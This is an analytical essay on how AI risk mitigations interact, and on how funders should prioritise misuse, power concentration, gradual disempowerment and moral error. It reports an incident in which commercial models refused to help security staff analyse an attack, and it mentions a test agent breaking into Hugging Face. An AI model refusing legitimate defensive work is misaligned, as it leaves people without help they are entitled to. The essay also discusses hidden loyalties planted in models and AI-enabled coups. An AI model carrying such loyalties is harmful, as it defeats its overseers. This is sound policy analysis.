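In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak places many of these conflicts on an axis from control to distribution. People who worry about misuse want to limit open-weight releases and keep the best models for governments and trusted parties, while those who worry about concentrated power want wide access and information about how governments and AI companies use their own systems. Barak doubts that either extreme would go well and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a 2019 paper that already weighed malicious use against concentration of power, and adds that technical answers are still missing.

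Amodei describes similar tensions between and within countries. Building AI slowly makes it safer but could let an autocracy get ahead. Democracies can stay ahead by giving their armies and intelligence services powerful AI, but those services could later turn it on their own citizens. Fear of AI-assisted terrorism could also push a country towards a surveillance state. He thinks American law would probably let the government record every conversation in public places. Until now nobody could have sorted through all the recordings, but a government could use AI to work out from them who is loyal.

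Amodei proposes ending sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He expects this to delay autocracies by a few years, which democracies could use to build AI more carefully. Companies in democracies could use up that delay by racing each other, so he also wants common legal rules for them. But a long lead also leaves fewer foreign rivals able to resist a coup in the leading country. Within democracies, he would rule out mass surveillance and propaganda entirely. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, since democracies may need them for defence but a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

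### What restricting access does to the total

Suppose that restricting the strongest models to vetted users lowers misuse from 5% to 2% and raises power concentration from 20% to 23%.

| How the failures overlap | Chance of avoiding all four before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 25% |
| Independent | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| Completely | 60% | 60% |

If the failures never overlap, the three points gained on misuse exactly offset the three lost on power concentration. If they overlap completely, moral error still determines the overall risk, so the restriction makes no difference. If they are independent, the restriction does slightly more harm than good, because a one-point change in power concentration affects the overall risk more than a one-point change in misuse.

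If the risks are independent, the restriction leaves the total unchanged when it raises the risk of power concentration by about 2.4 percentage points. A rise of two points would put the total at 41.3%, and a rise of four would put it at 40.2%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a lasting seizure of power that precisely, so these figures can't settle whether restriction is wise. But they show that a measure can more than halve one risk without improving the total.

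The result also depends on how bad each failure is. The calculation treats every catastrophic attack as fatal, but the earlier severity estimates assumed that civilisation would recover from four in five. Under those estimates, if restriction prevents fatal and recoverable attacks equally well, it reduces the overall risk of a fatal outcome only if it raises the risk of power concentration by less than about 0.7 percentage points. A much higher estimate of misuse risk reverses the conclusion. If the risk of fatal misuse starts at 20% and restriction cuts it to 8%, the chance of avoiding all four risks rises from 34.6% to 38.3%, even if restriction adds three points to the risk of power concentration.

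### Whom restriction delays

Restricting access to a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. A state's hackers might steal a model, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign model, while a small hospital's security staff may have none of these options.

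In Commey's illustrative figures, a skilled attacker needs 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and a defender needs 1.43. After one year, 61% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would have one, so releasing the model then would equip the remaining 39% of those attackers and 50% of defenders. It would also equip nearly all the opportunists, such as Amodei's disturbed loner, who have almost no other way to get the capability. Restriction therefore works best against unskilled attackers, who are the main reason to fear that AI will make biological attacks more common. Commey compares four release policies, from tight control to nearly unrestricted open weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

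The delay may be short. Commey cites an AISI finding from July 2026 that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent from an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. This is one incident, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

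A compromise is to give defenders a head start before public release. It works if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the release date. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate (λ = 0.95), a three-month head start succeeds 35% of the time and a six-month one 52%.

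Anthropic's Glasswing programme gave selected defenders early access to a model with much stronger hacking skills. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* calls the programme a useful precedent but points out that it let a few private actors decide who could prepare. Governments have also begun deciding who gets access. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that after the United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, other countries may turn to Chinese AI rather than depend on American permission. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order also provides for the US government to preview some models before anyone else, using a classified threshold to choose them. These arrangements create the exclusive access that one route to a coup requires and make it harder for outsiders to see,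 though none of them is itself a seizure of power.

### The case for tight control

Amodei's most concrete argument for strong safeguards is about biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for millions of people. He therefore expects prevention to remain the main defence until technology improves. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple an attacker's chance of success in some relevant areas.

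Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports much stricter control. If civilisation can't survive when anyone can cause mass destruction, it may have to accept some concentration of power. A society can at least try to limit a powerful government, but it can't negotiate with every potential mass murderer.

Some people propose merging the leading Western AI projects into one. One project would be safer from theft than several with equally good security, and it would have no Western rival to race. But nobody outside it would have comparable AI to check its leaders with. For this reason, *Should there be just one western AGI project?* tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

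AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licences and export controls, and that some researchers want to enforce a gap between closed and open models. Controlled access protects the two companies' revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. But as Commey notes, developers of open models have a similar conflict of interest, because they gain users and influence while misuse harms other people.

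The case for restricting dangerous knowledge is much stronger than the case for restricting whole models. Judges and journalists lose almost nothing when a classifier blocks help with pathogens, but they lose everything the model can do when it is reserved for a few organisations. If blocking that help lowered the risk of misuse only from 5% to 3% and left the risk of power concentration unchanged, the chance of avoiding all four risks would be 41.9%, higher than under the broader restriction.

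Keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the danger. Barak argues that national security and training the next model are among the riskiest uses of AI, so developers who trust a model with those should be able to make a public version safe enough. He concedes that a billion users can attack a model in ways that a company's own staff can't. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests that if a model is too dangerous to release, its developer should ask whether it is too dangerous to use internally.

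### Building a table of side effects

A table with a row for each measure and a column for each risk makes these effects harder to overlook. Each cell records how the risk would differ with and without the measure, giving the direction, the rough size and the evidence. If the effect depends on the version of the measure, each version should be judged separately. An unknown effect should not be recorded as zero.

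Experts could help fill in the cells, but only if researchers ask them about one measure at a time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the outlook for 24 risks, with and without a realistic set of mitigations. The experts judged that the mitigations would lower every risk, but by different amounts. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Since the experts judged the mitigations as a package, their answers can't show whether one measure would partly cancel another's effect.

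In the table below, a small change is about one percentage point and a large one is about three or more. The entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Moral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting models to vetted users | Large fall | Large rise | Unclear | Possible small rise |
| Open weights | Large rise | Small fall | Unclear | Possible small fall |
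| Verified pause | Unclear | Fall or rise, depending on design | Unclear | Possible large fall |
| AI-assisted oversight of government | Little change | Large fall | Possible small fall | Little change |
| Pandemic detection and similar defences | Small to large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The worked example left out the possible effect of restriction on moral error. If losing access stops outside researchers from testing the models for signs of feeling, moral error might rise by a percentage point, which would lower the total from 40.7% to 40.1%.

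### Why open weights are not the mirror image of restriction

Open release spreads power less than it seems to, because people who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A government with a million such chips could run more than 15,000 times as many copies as a campaign group with 64. Both would get equally good advice from the model, but only the government could run enough copies to automate a police force.

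The same obstacle limits misuse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Smaller models and cheaper chips weaken that protection over time, and anyone who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. It also describes the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers check developers' claims and study a model's internal workings. Such study might help them find hidden loyalties or evidence about whether the model can feel.

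A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out. That is a reason to wait when the risk of misuse is unclear, unless waiting lets someone gain a lead that also can't be reversed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* argues that open weights prevent power concentration but need strong defences against misuse, so it makes sense to build those defences before releasing the weights.

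### What a verified pause would do

The most detailed recent proposal for slowing AI down is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also known as Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They track chips, move them to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors inspect the work. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

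The table leaves out the plan's main purpose, to give researchers time to solve alignment. Someone who wants a pause for that reason might accept several bad side effects. The plan's details matter more than the delay itself for the risks that remain after alignment.

Plan A tries to spread power while it slows AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI companies should publish how they train their models and what values they put into them. Competitors and other countries could then catch up, so no company or president would control the only army of AI geniuses. This might make power less concentrated but increase misuse. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that published techniques could make open-weight models people already have much more dangerous. Another pointed out that nobody can make the research secret again if publishing it turns out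 to be a mistake. Control and distribution therefore still conflict during a pause.

Barak welcomes the plan's openness and wants a verified pause to remain an option, but he has several reservations:

- If companies stop training new models but keep selling existing ones, they may compete even harder for customers.
- Inspectors could mistake training for ordinary use of a model, and inspections strict enough to prevent this could themselves concentrate power.
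- A pause could protect today's leaders from competitors, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb.
- Governments may not use the time well. They reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change, and many AI risks look more like climate change.

A longer pause may also need stricter enforcement. *Introducing Plan A* warns that people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on university-grade hardware, and that preventing this could require measures that seem authoritarian. Chips would also accumulate during the pause. Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, so the plan calls for destroying new data centres if the deal collapses.

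Plan A might not prevent gradual disempowerment. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs and everyone lives on a dividend, so workers have lost their bargaining power long before the pause ends. Around 2040 people give AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, which may be safer than leaving those weapons to people, while human governments keep control of day-to-day policy. Plan A looks more hopeful on moral error, because it gives people years to debate which values to give AI, though another reader worried that believers might use the same AI to avoid ever changing their minds.

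Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. A funder should therefore discount its benefits for the chance that it never happens, and separately consider what a weaker or unverified pause would do.

### Watching governments without watching everyone

AI tools that let courts and journalists examine a government could also let the government monitor its citizens. For example, a tool that can expose a campaign against the opposition by reading every tax inspector's instructions can also help the government run such a campaign by reading every taxpayer's messages.

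Privacy and protection against misuse also conflict. An AI company that keeps no record of what its customers ask may miss someone designing a weapon, but if it keeps everything, a government could demand the records. Barak suggests letting AI monitors, but no humans, read the data, under strict rules about what the monitors may report and how long anyone may keep the data. That would help only if someone independent of both the company and the government could check that the rules were followed.

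Defences against pandemics have fewer side effects, though the side effects vary by measure. Cleaning the air in public buildings and testing sewage for viruses can both be done without identifying anyone. Stay-at-home orders, which Barak mentions as a last resort, give governments much more power over people. Physical controls on DNA and laboratory equipment fall in between, since they affect a small number of buyers.

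A defence that lowered the risk of misuse by one percentage point, without affecting the other risks, would raise the chance of avoiding all four to 41.5%. The restriction in the worked example lowers the risk of misuse by three points, but the chance of avoiding all four is then 40.7%.

### Measures said to help with several risks

Barak thinks better technical safety would be good in most cases, and crucial for addressing risks other than misalignment too. Courts can't use AI to oversee a government unless they can trust the AI, and more predictable systems should make a general breakdown less likely.

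Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. People can't carry out an elaborate plan with an AI they can't control, so training a system to follow instructions also makes it more useful to people with harmful plans. Developers can use the same techniques to give a safe model malicious goals. Even corrigibility, which lets people correct an AI's goals, could let someone replace good goals with bad ones.

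They are more hopeful about robustness, a system's ability to behave reliably when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Robustness makes a model harder to trick but doesn't directly give anyone finer control over its goals. Their argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques, but it is enough to show that the table needs more than one row for "technical safety". Robustness should lower misuse. More obedient AI might help a court and a dictator equally, so its effect on power concentration depends on who else can check the system.

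The effect of information security also depends on whom it stops. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends security strong enough to stop thieves, and also to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with its models or using them without safeguards. Security that stops only outsiders would reduce misuse but do nothing about a faction at the top of the company. Forethought also recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties. If courts, universities and opposition parties used the models on the developer's servers, they could act as a check on powerful people without holding copies that a thief could steal.

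A restriction may not be worth adding even when it is combined with a safeguard against its side effects. Suppose AI-assisted oversight lowers the risk of power concentration from 20% to 17%, which raises the chance of avoiding all four risks to 42.6%. Adding the restriction from the worked example returns power concentration to 20% and lowers misuse to 2%, so the chance of avoiding all four falls to 42.3%. This is better than doing nothing but worse than oversight alone. If oversight also reduced the restriction's side effect from three percentage points to one, perhaps because courts could inspect how vetted users worked with the models, the chance would be 43.4% and the restriction would be worth adding.

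## Deciding where extra effort does most good

A funder should compare how much an extra pound spent on each risk would raise the overall chance of a good future. The likelihood of each risk is not enough to decide this, because a million pounds might remove much of one risk and hardly any of the other. In the illustrative figures, moral error is eight times as likely as misuse, but spending on misuse could still do more good if misuse is much easier to reduce.

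To estimate how much spending on one risk raises the chance of avoiding all four, the funder multiplies the number of percentage points the money takes off that risk by how much each point removed raises that chance. The gain per point depends on how the failures overlap. If the money also raises or lowers the other risks, the funder counts those changes in the same way.

### Why the largest risk may not come first

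Suppose the same budget could cut the risk of power concentration by five percentage points, of gradual disempowerment or misuse by three, or of moral error by two. These figures are also invented, but the risk of moral error would plausibly fall least, because a funder can pay auditors to look for hidden loyalties in military AI, while nobody has a tested way to improve a whole society's values.

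| Risk | Cut | Gain if additive | Gain if independent | Gain if weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Power concentration | 5 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Moral error | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Power concentration comes first if the risks are additive or independent. With independence, a point off moral error is worth a third more than a point off power concentration, but the budget removes two and a half times as many points of power concentration. If the failures overlap completely, only work on moral error helps. (As before, its gain would be half as large, 1.0, if the work helped evenly across all the futures that moral error ruins.)

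The ranking changes if the budget could instead halve any one of the four risks. Halving moral error would gain 20 points if the risks are additive, 13.7 if independent and 20 if weakest-link. Halving power concentration would gain 10, 5.1 and 0 points in the same three cases. Moral error now comes first in all three, so the ranking here depends more on whether the budget removes a fixed number of points or a fixed proportion of a risk than on which formula is right.

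A funder can't decide where extra effort does most good by choosing a convenient unit of progress, such as halving a risk. Some projects do reduce a risk by a fixed proportion. A screening rule that stops half of all attempted attacks does so whether attempts are rare or common. But "halve moral error" doesn't describe a project, and assuming that every risk is equally easy to halve commits the funder to working on the largest one.

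The table also assumes that every failure destroys all of the future's value. On the earlier severity estimates, catastrophic misuse loses about a quarter of that value on average, because civilisation usually recovers. In the additive case, cutting the risk of misuse by three points would then add about 0.7 points of value rather than 3. Cutting the risk of power concentration by five points would still add 4.4.

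### Tractability and neglectedness

Funders often estimate the effect of extra money by multiplying three factors: the scale of a problem, its tractability (how easily extra work reduces it) and its neglectedness (how little others spend on it).

gain per pound = (gain from removing 1% of the risk) × (% of the risk removed by 1% more resources) × (% increase in resources from one pound)

If the risks are independent, removing 1% of moral error gains about 13 times as much as removing 1% of misuse. If the world spends £500 million a year on preventing misuse and £20 million on preventing moral error, another million pounds would increase the first budget by 0.2% and the second by 5%, which is 25 times as much. Multiplying the two ratios, the extra million would do more than 300 times as much good if spent on moral error, provided that both problems are equally tractable.

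The result depends mostly on that proviso. A field may be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it, in which case 5% more money might achieve nothing. Scale and neglectedness are much easier to look up or guess than tractability, but a funder who ignores tractability, or assumes it is equal everywhere, will get a large, precise-looking ratio that means very little.

Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish, since early money pays for the best projects and later money for worse ones. But returns can also increase. If an attacker knows which of 38 DNA suppliers don't screen their orders, persuading the 37th to start achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can still order from the 38th. Persuading the 38th leaves no unscreened supplier, so earlier spending has made the next pound more valuable. The amount others have spent is therefore only a clue, and the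 funder still has to find out what the next pound would buy.

### When prevention takes a large share of income

Most grants are tiny compared with the world economy, but a long pause in AI development could cost everyone a noticeable share of their income. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why the usual rule, to avert a catastrophe whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, can fail at that scale.

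In their simplest example, society consumes 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit later if no catastrophe struck. Two catastrophes will certainly strike in between unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so together they would cut later consumption to a quarter of a unit. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so each halving hurts more than the one before. If society does nothing, its total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

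Society can avert a catastrophe by giving up a share of its consumption in both periods. It would give up as much as 40% to avert either of the two catastrophes if the other still strikes. To avert both, it would give up at most 60%, which is less than the 80% sum, because a further cut hurts more when someone has already lost 40% of their income.

Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each is worth averting on its own, since society would give up as much as 40% to do so. But society should avert only one, because welfare is −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. After paying to avert one, it would give up at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% cost. If the cost were below a third, society should avert both, and if it were above 40%, neither.

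Averting the worst catastrophe first and working down the list can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example in which averting the worst of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A society that could avert only one should choose the worst, but if it can avert more than one, the best plan is to avert the other two and leave the worst unaverted.

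When there are many small catastrophes, averting each one can be worth the cost on its own even though averting all of them is not. If averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert about 17 and leave the rest, however many there are. If its welfare falls more steeply as consumption drops, it should avert only nine or even six.

All of this happens because the costs make society poorer. A research grant, an audit programme or free screening software for DNA suppliers costs far too little to have that effect, and Martin and Pindyck confirm that the usual rule works when projects are few and small, so their result gives a foundation no reason to ignore the second-worst risk. It matters to a government considering a long pause, a rebuilt public health system and a ban on some profitable uses of AI, because each might pass a cost-benefit test on its own even if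 all three together are too expensive.

### Whether other dangers raise or lower the value of prevention

The society in that example would give up 33% of its consumption to avert a catastrophe if it faced no other. It would give up 40% if another catastrophe were on the way, because the other danger makes prevention more valuable.

If the other catastrophe halves consumption from 1 to 0.5, preventing a second halving saves a quarter of a unit of consumption instead of half a unit. But each unit matters more to people who are already poor. If welfare is −1 divided by consumption, preventing a fall from 1 to 0.5 gains one unit of welfare, and preventing a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 gains two.

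The balance depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The example sets it at 2. If it were 1, welfare would be the logarithm of consumption, so each halving would reduce welfare by the same amount and the other danger would not change the value of prevention. Below 1, the other danger would make prevention less valuable. Martin and Pindyck report that economists in finance and macroeconomics usually put risk aversion between 2 and 5, so for losses that people survive, other dangers usually raise the value of prevention.

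If another danger would end everything, it lowers the value of preventing a coup, because nobody would be left to benefit. The five-point cut in the risk of power concentration raises the chance of avoiding all four risks by 5 points if the other three risks are zero, and by 2.6 points at their illustrative levels. If moral error were 80% likely, the increase would be only 0.9 points. A recession, by contrast, makes help more valuable because it leaves people needing it more than before.

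The same kind of disaster can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for preventing others, depending on whether people recover from it. A later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), considers pandemics that kill many people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. It estimates that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption to avert such pandemics, and that a good part of this comes from the separate threat of economic collapse. The threat of a recoverable cyberattack that wrecked the economy could similarly strengthen the case for pandemic defence, while a high chance of permanent dictatorship would weaken it.

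Individuals who face several risks of death are an intermediate case. According to *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001), a background risk of death lowers what a person would pay to reduce another one, under reasonable assumptions about how they value money for themselves and their heirs. The effect can be substantial when the background risk is large but is negligible when that risk is small. The "dead anyway" effect, as economists call it, works in the opposite direction. Somebody who will probably die soon has little reason to save money, so they might as well spend it on a slim chance of survival. A funder whose budget is reserved for catastrophic risks can ignore the "dead anyway" effect, because it will spend the money on one of those risks regardless.

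The first effect nearly disappears when all the risks are small, since independent risks are then almost additive. The philosopher Adam Elga notes in an online discussion that the difference is modest when each risk leaves more than a 90% chance of survival. Differences in cost will usually matter more.

### How other people respond

These calculations hold everybody else's efforts fixed. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that this underestimates the benefit of programmes against a single disease, because preventing one cause of death changes what people do about the others.

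The argument starts from the fact that a person can die only once. If a baby is likely to die of tetanus soon after birth, eating better in pregnancy or going to a clinic early does less to keep the child alive. A tetanus vaccine makes those efforts worthwhile. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), an earlier version of the argument, adds that people will spend only on preventing the most immediate causes of death, so they tend to equalise the risks they face. Lowering one risk then leads them to lower the rest.

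Dow and colleagues tested this with data on tetanus vaccination from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They found that mothers who received the vaccine in pregnancy had heavier babies, as Mwabu (2008) reports in *The Production of Child Health in Kenya*. Since the vaccine has no direct effect on birth weight, Dow and colleagues concluded that vaccinated mothers had taken better care of themselves.

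This evidence is clever, but it has other possible explanations. Women who get vaccinated might have looked after themselves anyway. Dow and colleagues reduced this problem by using data that followed the same mothers over time. Clinics may also give nutrition advice during vaccination visits, and that advice, rather than the baby's better prospects, could explain the extra weight. Mwabu found a similar association in Kenya, but he had no data on the behaviour that was supposed to cause it, and birth weights were missing for 46% of the children, mostly those born at home. Ajakaiye and Mwabu (2007), in *The Demand for Reproductive Health Services*, warn that mothers may never respond this way if they don't know which kinds of care help.

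Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, also points out a weakness in the theory, which is that people equalise their risks only if they know when each cause would kill them. Suppose one cause alone would kill a person after exactly 50 years and a second after exactly 100. Removing the second would not lengthen the person's life, so this is a pure weakest-link problem. Now suppose each cause can strike at any time, at a constant rate, and that 50 and 100 years are only averages. Life expectancy with both causes present is 33 years, and removing the second raises it to 50. Chang still finds it plausible that different kinds of prevention encourage one another, but only under certain conditions. Otherwise, spending money on one may leave less for another.

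Something similar could happen with AI risks. If the four risks are independent, halving the risk of moral error would make each percentage-point reduction in any other risk worth a third more, so other funders would have reason to do more about misuse and coups. But a mother cares directly whether her baby lives, whereas an AI company that saves money by dropping its bioweapons classifier gains no extra reason to keep it when society becomes more likely to treat digital minds well in the next century. A government might even respond to a large private grant for pandemic detection by cutting its own spending. A funder should count on a helpful response only if it can name who would respond and why.

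### Whether to specialise or spread

If humanity must avoid every risk, somebody should work on each of them, but a single funder need not work on them all. With one budget and independent risks, a funder gains 2.6 points by spending everything on power concentration, compared with 1.7 by dividing the money equally among the four risks.

Spreading effort across risks becomes worthwhile when returns diminish. Suppose each further budget spent on the same risk achieves half as much as the one before. The first budget should still go to power concentration, cutting that risk from 20% to 15%. A second would cut it by only 2.5 more percentage points, so it does more good on another risk. With four budgets, the best plan is to spend one on each risk, which raises the chance of avoiding all four from 41% to 48%. Spending all four on power concentration would raise it to 46%.

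Chang gives a rule for a smoother kind of diminishing returns, in which doubling the spending on a cause of death halves its hazard. If each cause strikes at a constant rate, the best plan spends on each in proportion to its remaining hazard. The same rule works for the four AI risks if they are independent and doubling the spending on each also halves its hazard. Suppose the world now spends equal amounts on all four. It could do better with the same total by moving money until the shares were as follows.

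| Risk | Present share | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 25% | 13% |
| Power concentration | 25% | 27% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 25% | 19% |
| Moral error | 25% | 41% |

The chance of avoiding all four risks would rise from 41% to 47%. Moral error has ten times the hazard of misuse but gets about three times the money, because each extra pound spent on it achieves less than the last. The rule depends on an assumption about how much spending reduces each hazard, and for moral error in particular, nobody knows whether doubling the spending would halve the hazard or barely change it.

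If the failures overlap completely, all the money should go to moral error at first, until its risk has fallen to 20%, the same as that of power concentration. After that, reducing either risk alone gains nothing, so the money has to reduce both together.

A small foundation can therefore specialise, while a large government should cover several risks. The foundation will often learn more about its field by specialising. But every small foundation may read the same table and choose power concentration. If four foundations with one budget each do this, they get the worse of the two results above. They can avoid it by telling each other their plans, or by each comparing the risks as they will be after the others have spent their money.

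### How long the rescued future lasts

A good future is worth less if some later disaster soon ends it. The philosopher David Thorstad builds an argument on this in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model from Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and in every century there is the same chance r that humanity dies out. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

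With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving brings the value of this century, v, plus that of the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

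fr × v/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. If the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save the future, but that future is shorter on average. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, compared with half a century if the risk is 2%.

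Thorstad shows that more generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows by a fixed amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value when the risk is 20%, and 50 times that value when it is 0.2%. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of a century's value if the risk starts at 20%.

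The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 20 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth about 2.8 centuries, since humanity will probably not survive the other nine. The later risk also has to be extremely low for humanity to last very long. As *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out, even a risk of 0.001% every thousand years leaves only about a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years.

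Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. According to a summary by Riley Harris, he considers three reasons to think it is: people may grow wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and humanity may spread to other planets. He finds none convincing. Settling Mars, for example, would do little against bioterrorism. Some readers of the summary replied that he had left out the main reason people give, which is that AGI could make humanity permanently safe. Another reader defended the omission, saying that this claim is unproven and needs a separate argument.

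The omission matters a good deal for risks that remain after alignment. If AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, people could use them to guard against later dangers, or a dictator could use them to stay in power forever. Either way, this century could determine much of what follows, contrary to Thorstad's assumption of constant risk. But nobody has shown that aligned AI would bring the risk down to something like 0.1% a century and keep it there.

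His result matters less for choosing among the four risks. A shorter future lowers the value of avoiding each of them by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same if the safeguards against them last equally long. The result does favour durable safeguards, because in his model removing all risk for ten centuries is worth ten times as much as removing it for one. A classifier protects people only until a comparable model appears without one, whereas a constitutional limit on who may command an automated army could last for generations. The case for durability is weaker if the danger is temporary, since a safeguard that lasts until the danger has passed is then nearly as good as a permanent one.

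### Choosing when the formula is uncertain

If a funder has to choose before anyone knows how the failures overlap, it can assign a probability to each possible pattern of overlap and average the gains using those probabilities as weights. This is valid because every gain in the first table is measured in percentage points on the chance of avoiding all four risks. Averaging results from different CES formulas would not be valid, since the same scores mean different things in each.

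Suppose the funder thinks there is a 25% chance that the risks are additive, a 50% chance that they are independent and a 25% chance that they are weakest-link. Spending the budget on power concentration would then gain 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.7 for moral error and 1.4 for either of the others. Power concentration comes first even though there is a one-in-four chance that work on it achieves nothing.

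For moral error to come first, the funder would have to be more than 37% sure that the risks overlap completely if the alternative is that they are independent, and more than 60% sure if the alternative is that they are additive. Partial overlap is not enough by itself to put moral error first. In the earlier example with a competent and an incompetent world, where a common cause raises all four risks together, work on power concentration still gains more than work on moral error. It gains 2.7 points against 1.4 if the work lowers each risk by the same number of points in both worlds, and 1.7 against 1.1 if it lowers each risk by the same proportion.

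Some funders would rather avoid a serious mistake than have the best average gain. Funding work on power concentration gains 2 points less than the best choice if the risks turn out to be weakest-link, and funding work on moral error gains 3 points less if they turn out to be additive. A funder who splits the money equally between the two falls short of the best choice by at most 1.5 points, but its average gain drops from 2.5 to 2.1. A government that has to defend its decision afterwards may reasonably accept that lower average, but a foundation that only wants the best chance of a good future has no reason to.

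### Which research is worth paying for

Research on how the risks combine is useful to a funder only if some possible result would change its decision. In this example, power concentration comes first whether the risks are additive or independent, so finding out which they are has no practical value, but finding out whether the failures overlap almost completely could be valuable.

If the funder could learn for certain which formula is right before funding any work, it would fund work on moral error in the weakest-link case and on power concentration otherwise. Its average gain would rise from 2.5 points to 3.0. If gains shrink in proportion to the money left, it could spend up to about a sixth of its budget on finding out which formula is right and still average more than 2.5 points.

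Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a study only has to say whether the failures overlap completely, and it is right four times out of five. Its result could still change the decision, but the average gain would rise by only 0.13 points, and the study would be worth about 5% of the budget. A large funder could probably check whether companies that weaken their misuse safeguards also neglect oversight and digital minds for much less than 5% of its budget. A small foundation might do better to wait for someone else to pay for the study. One good study serves every funder, so this is a best-shot problem, and each funder acting alone will tend to spend too little.

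Learning how tractable each risk is may be worth at least as much. The five-point cut in power concentration is a guess, and it could be the average of two equally likely results, a one-point cut and a nine-point cut. If the funder could find out which it would get, it would switch to moral error when the cut was only one point, and its average gain would rise by 0.6 points, slightly more than from learning the formula. Small trials can provide some of this information. A funder could pay researchers to plant hidden loyalties in test models, see how many of the loyalties independent auditors find, and only then decide whether to put the rest of its money into auditing.
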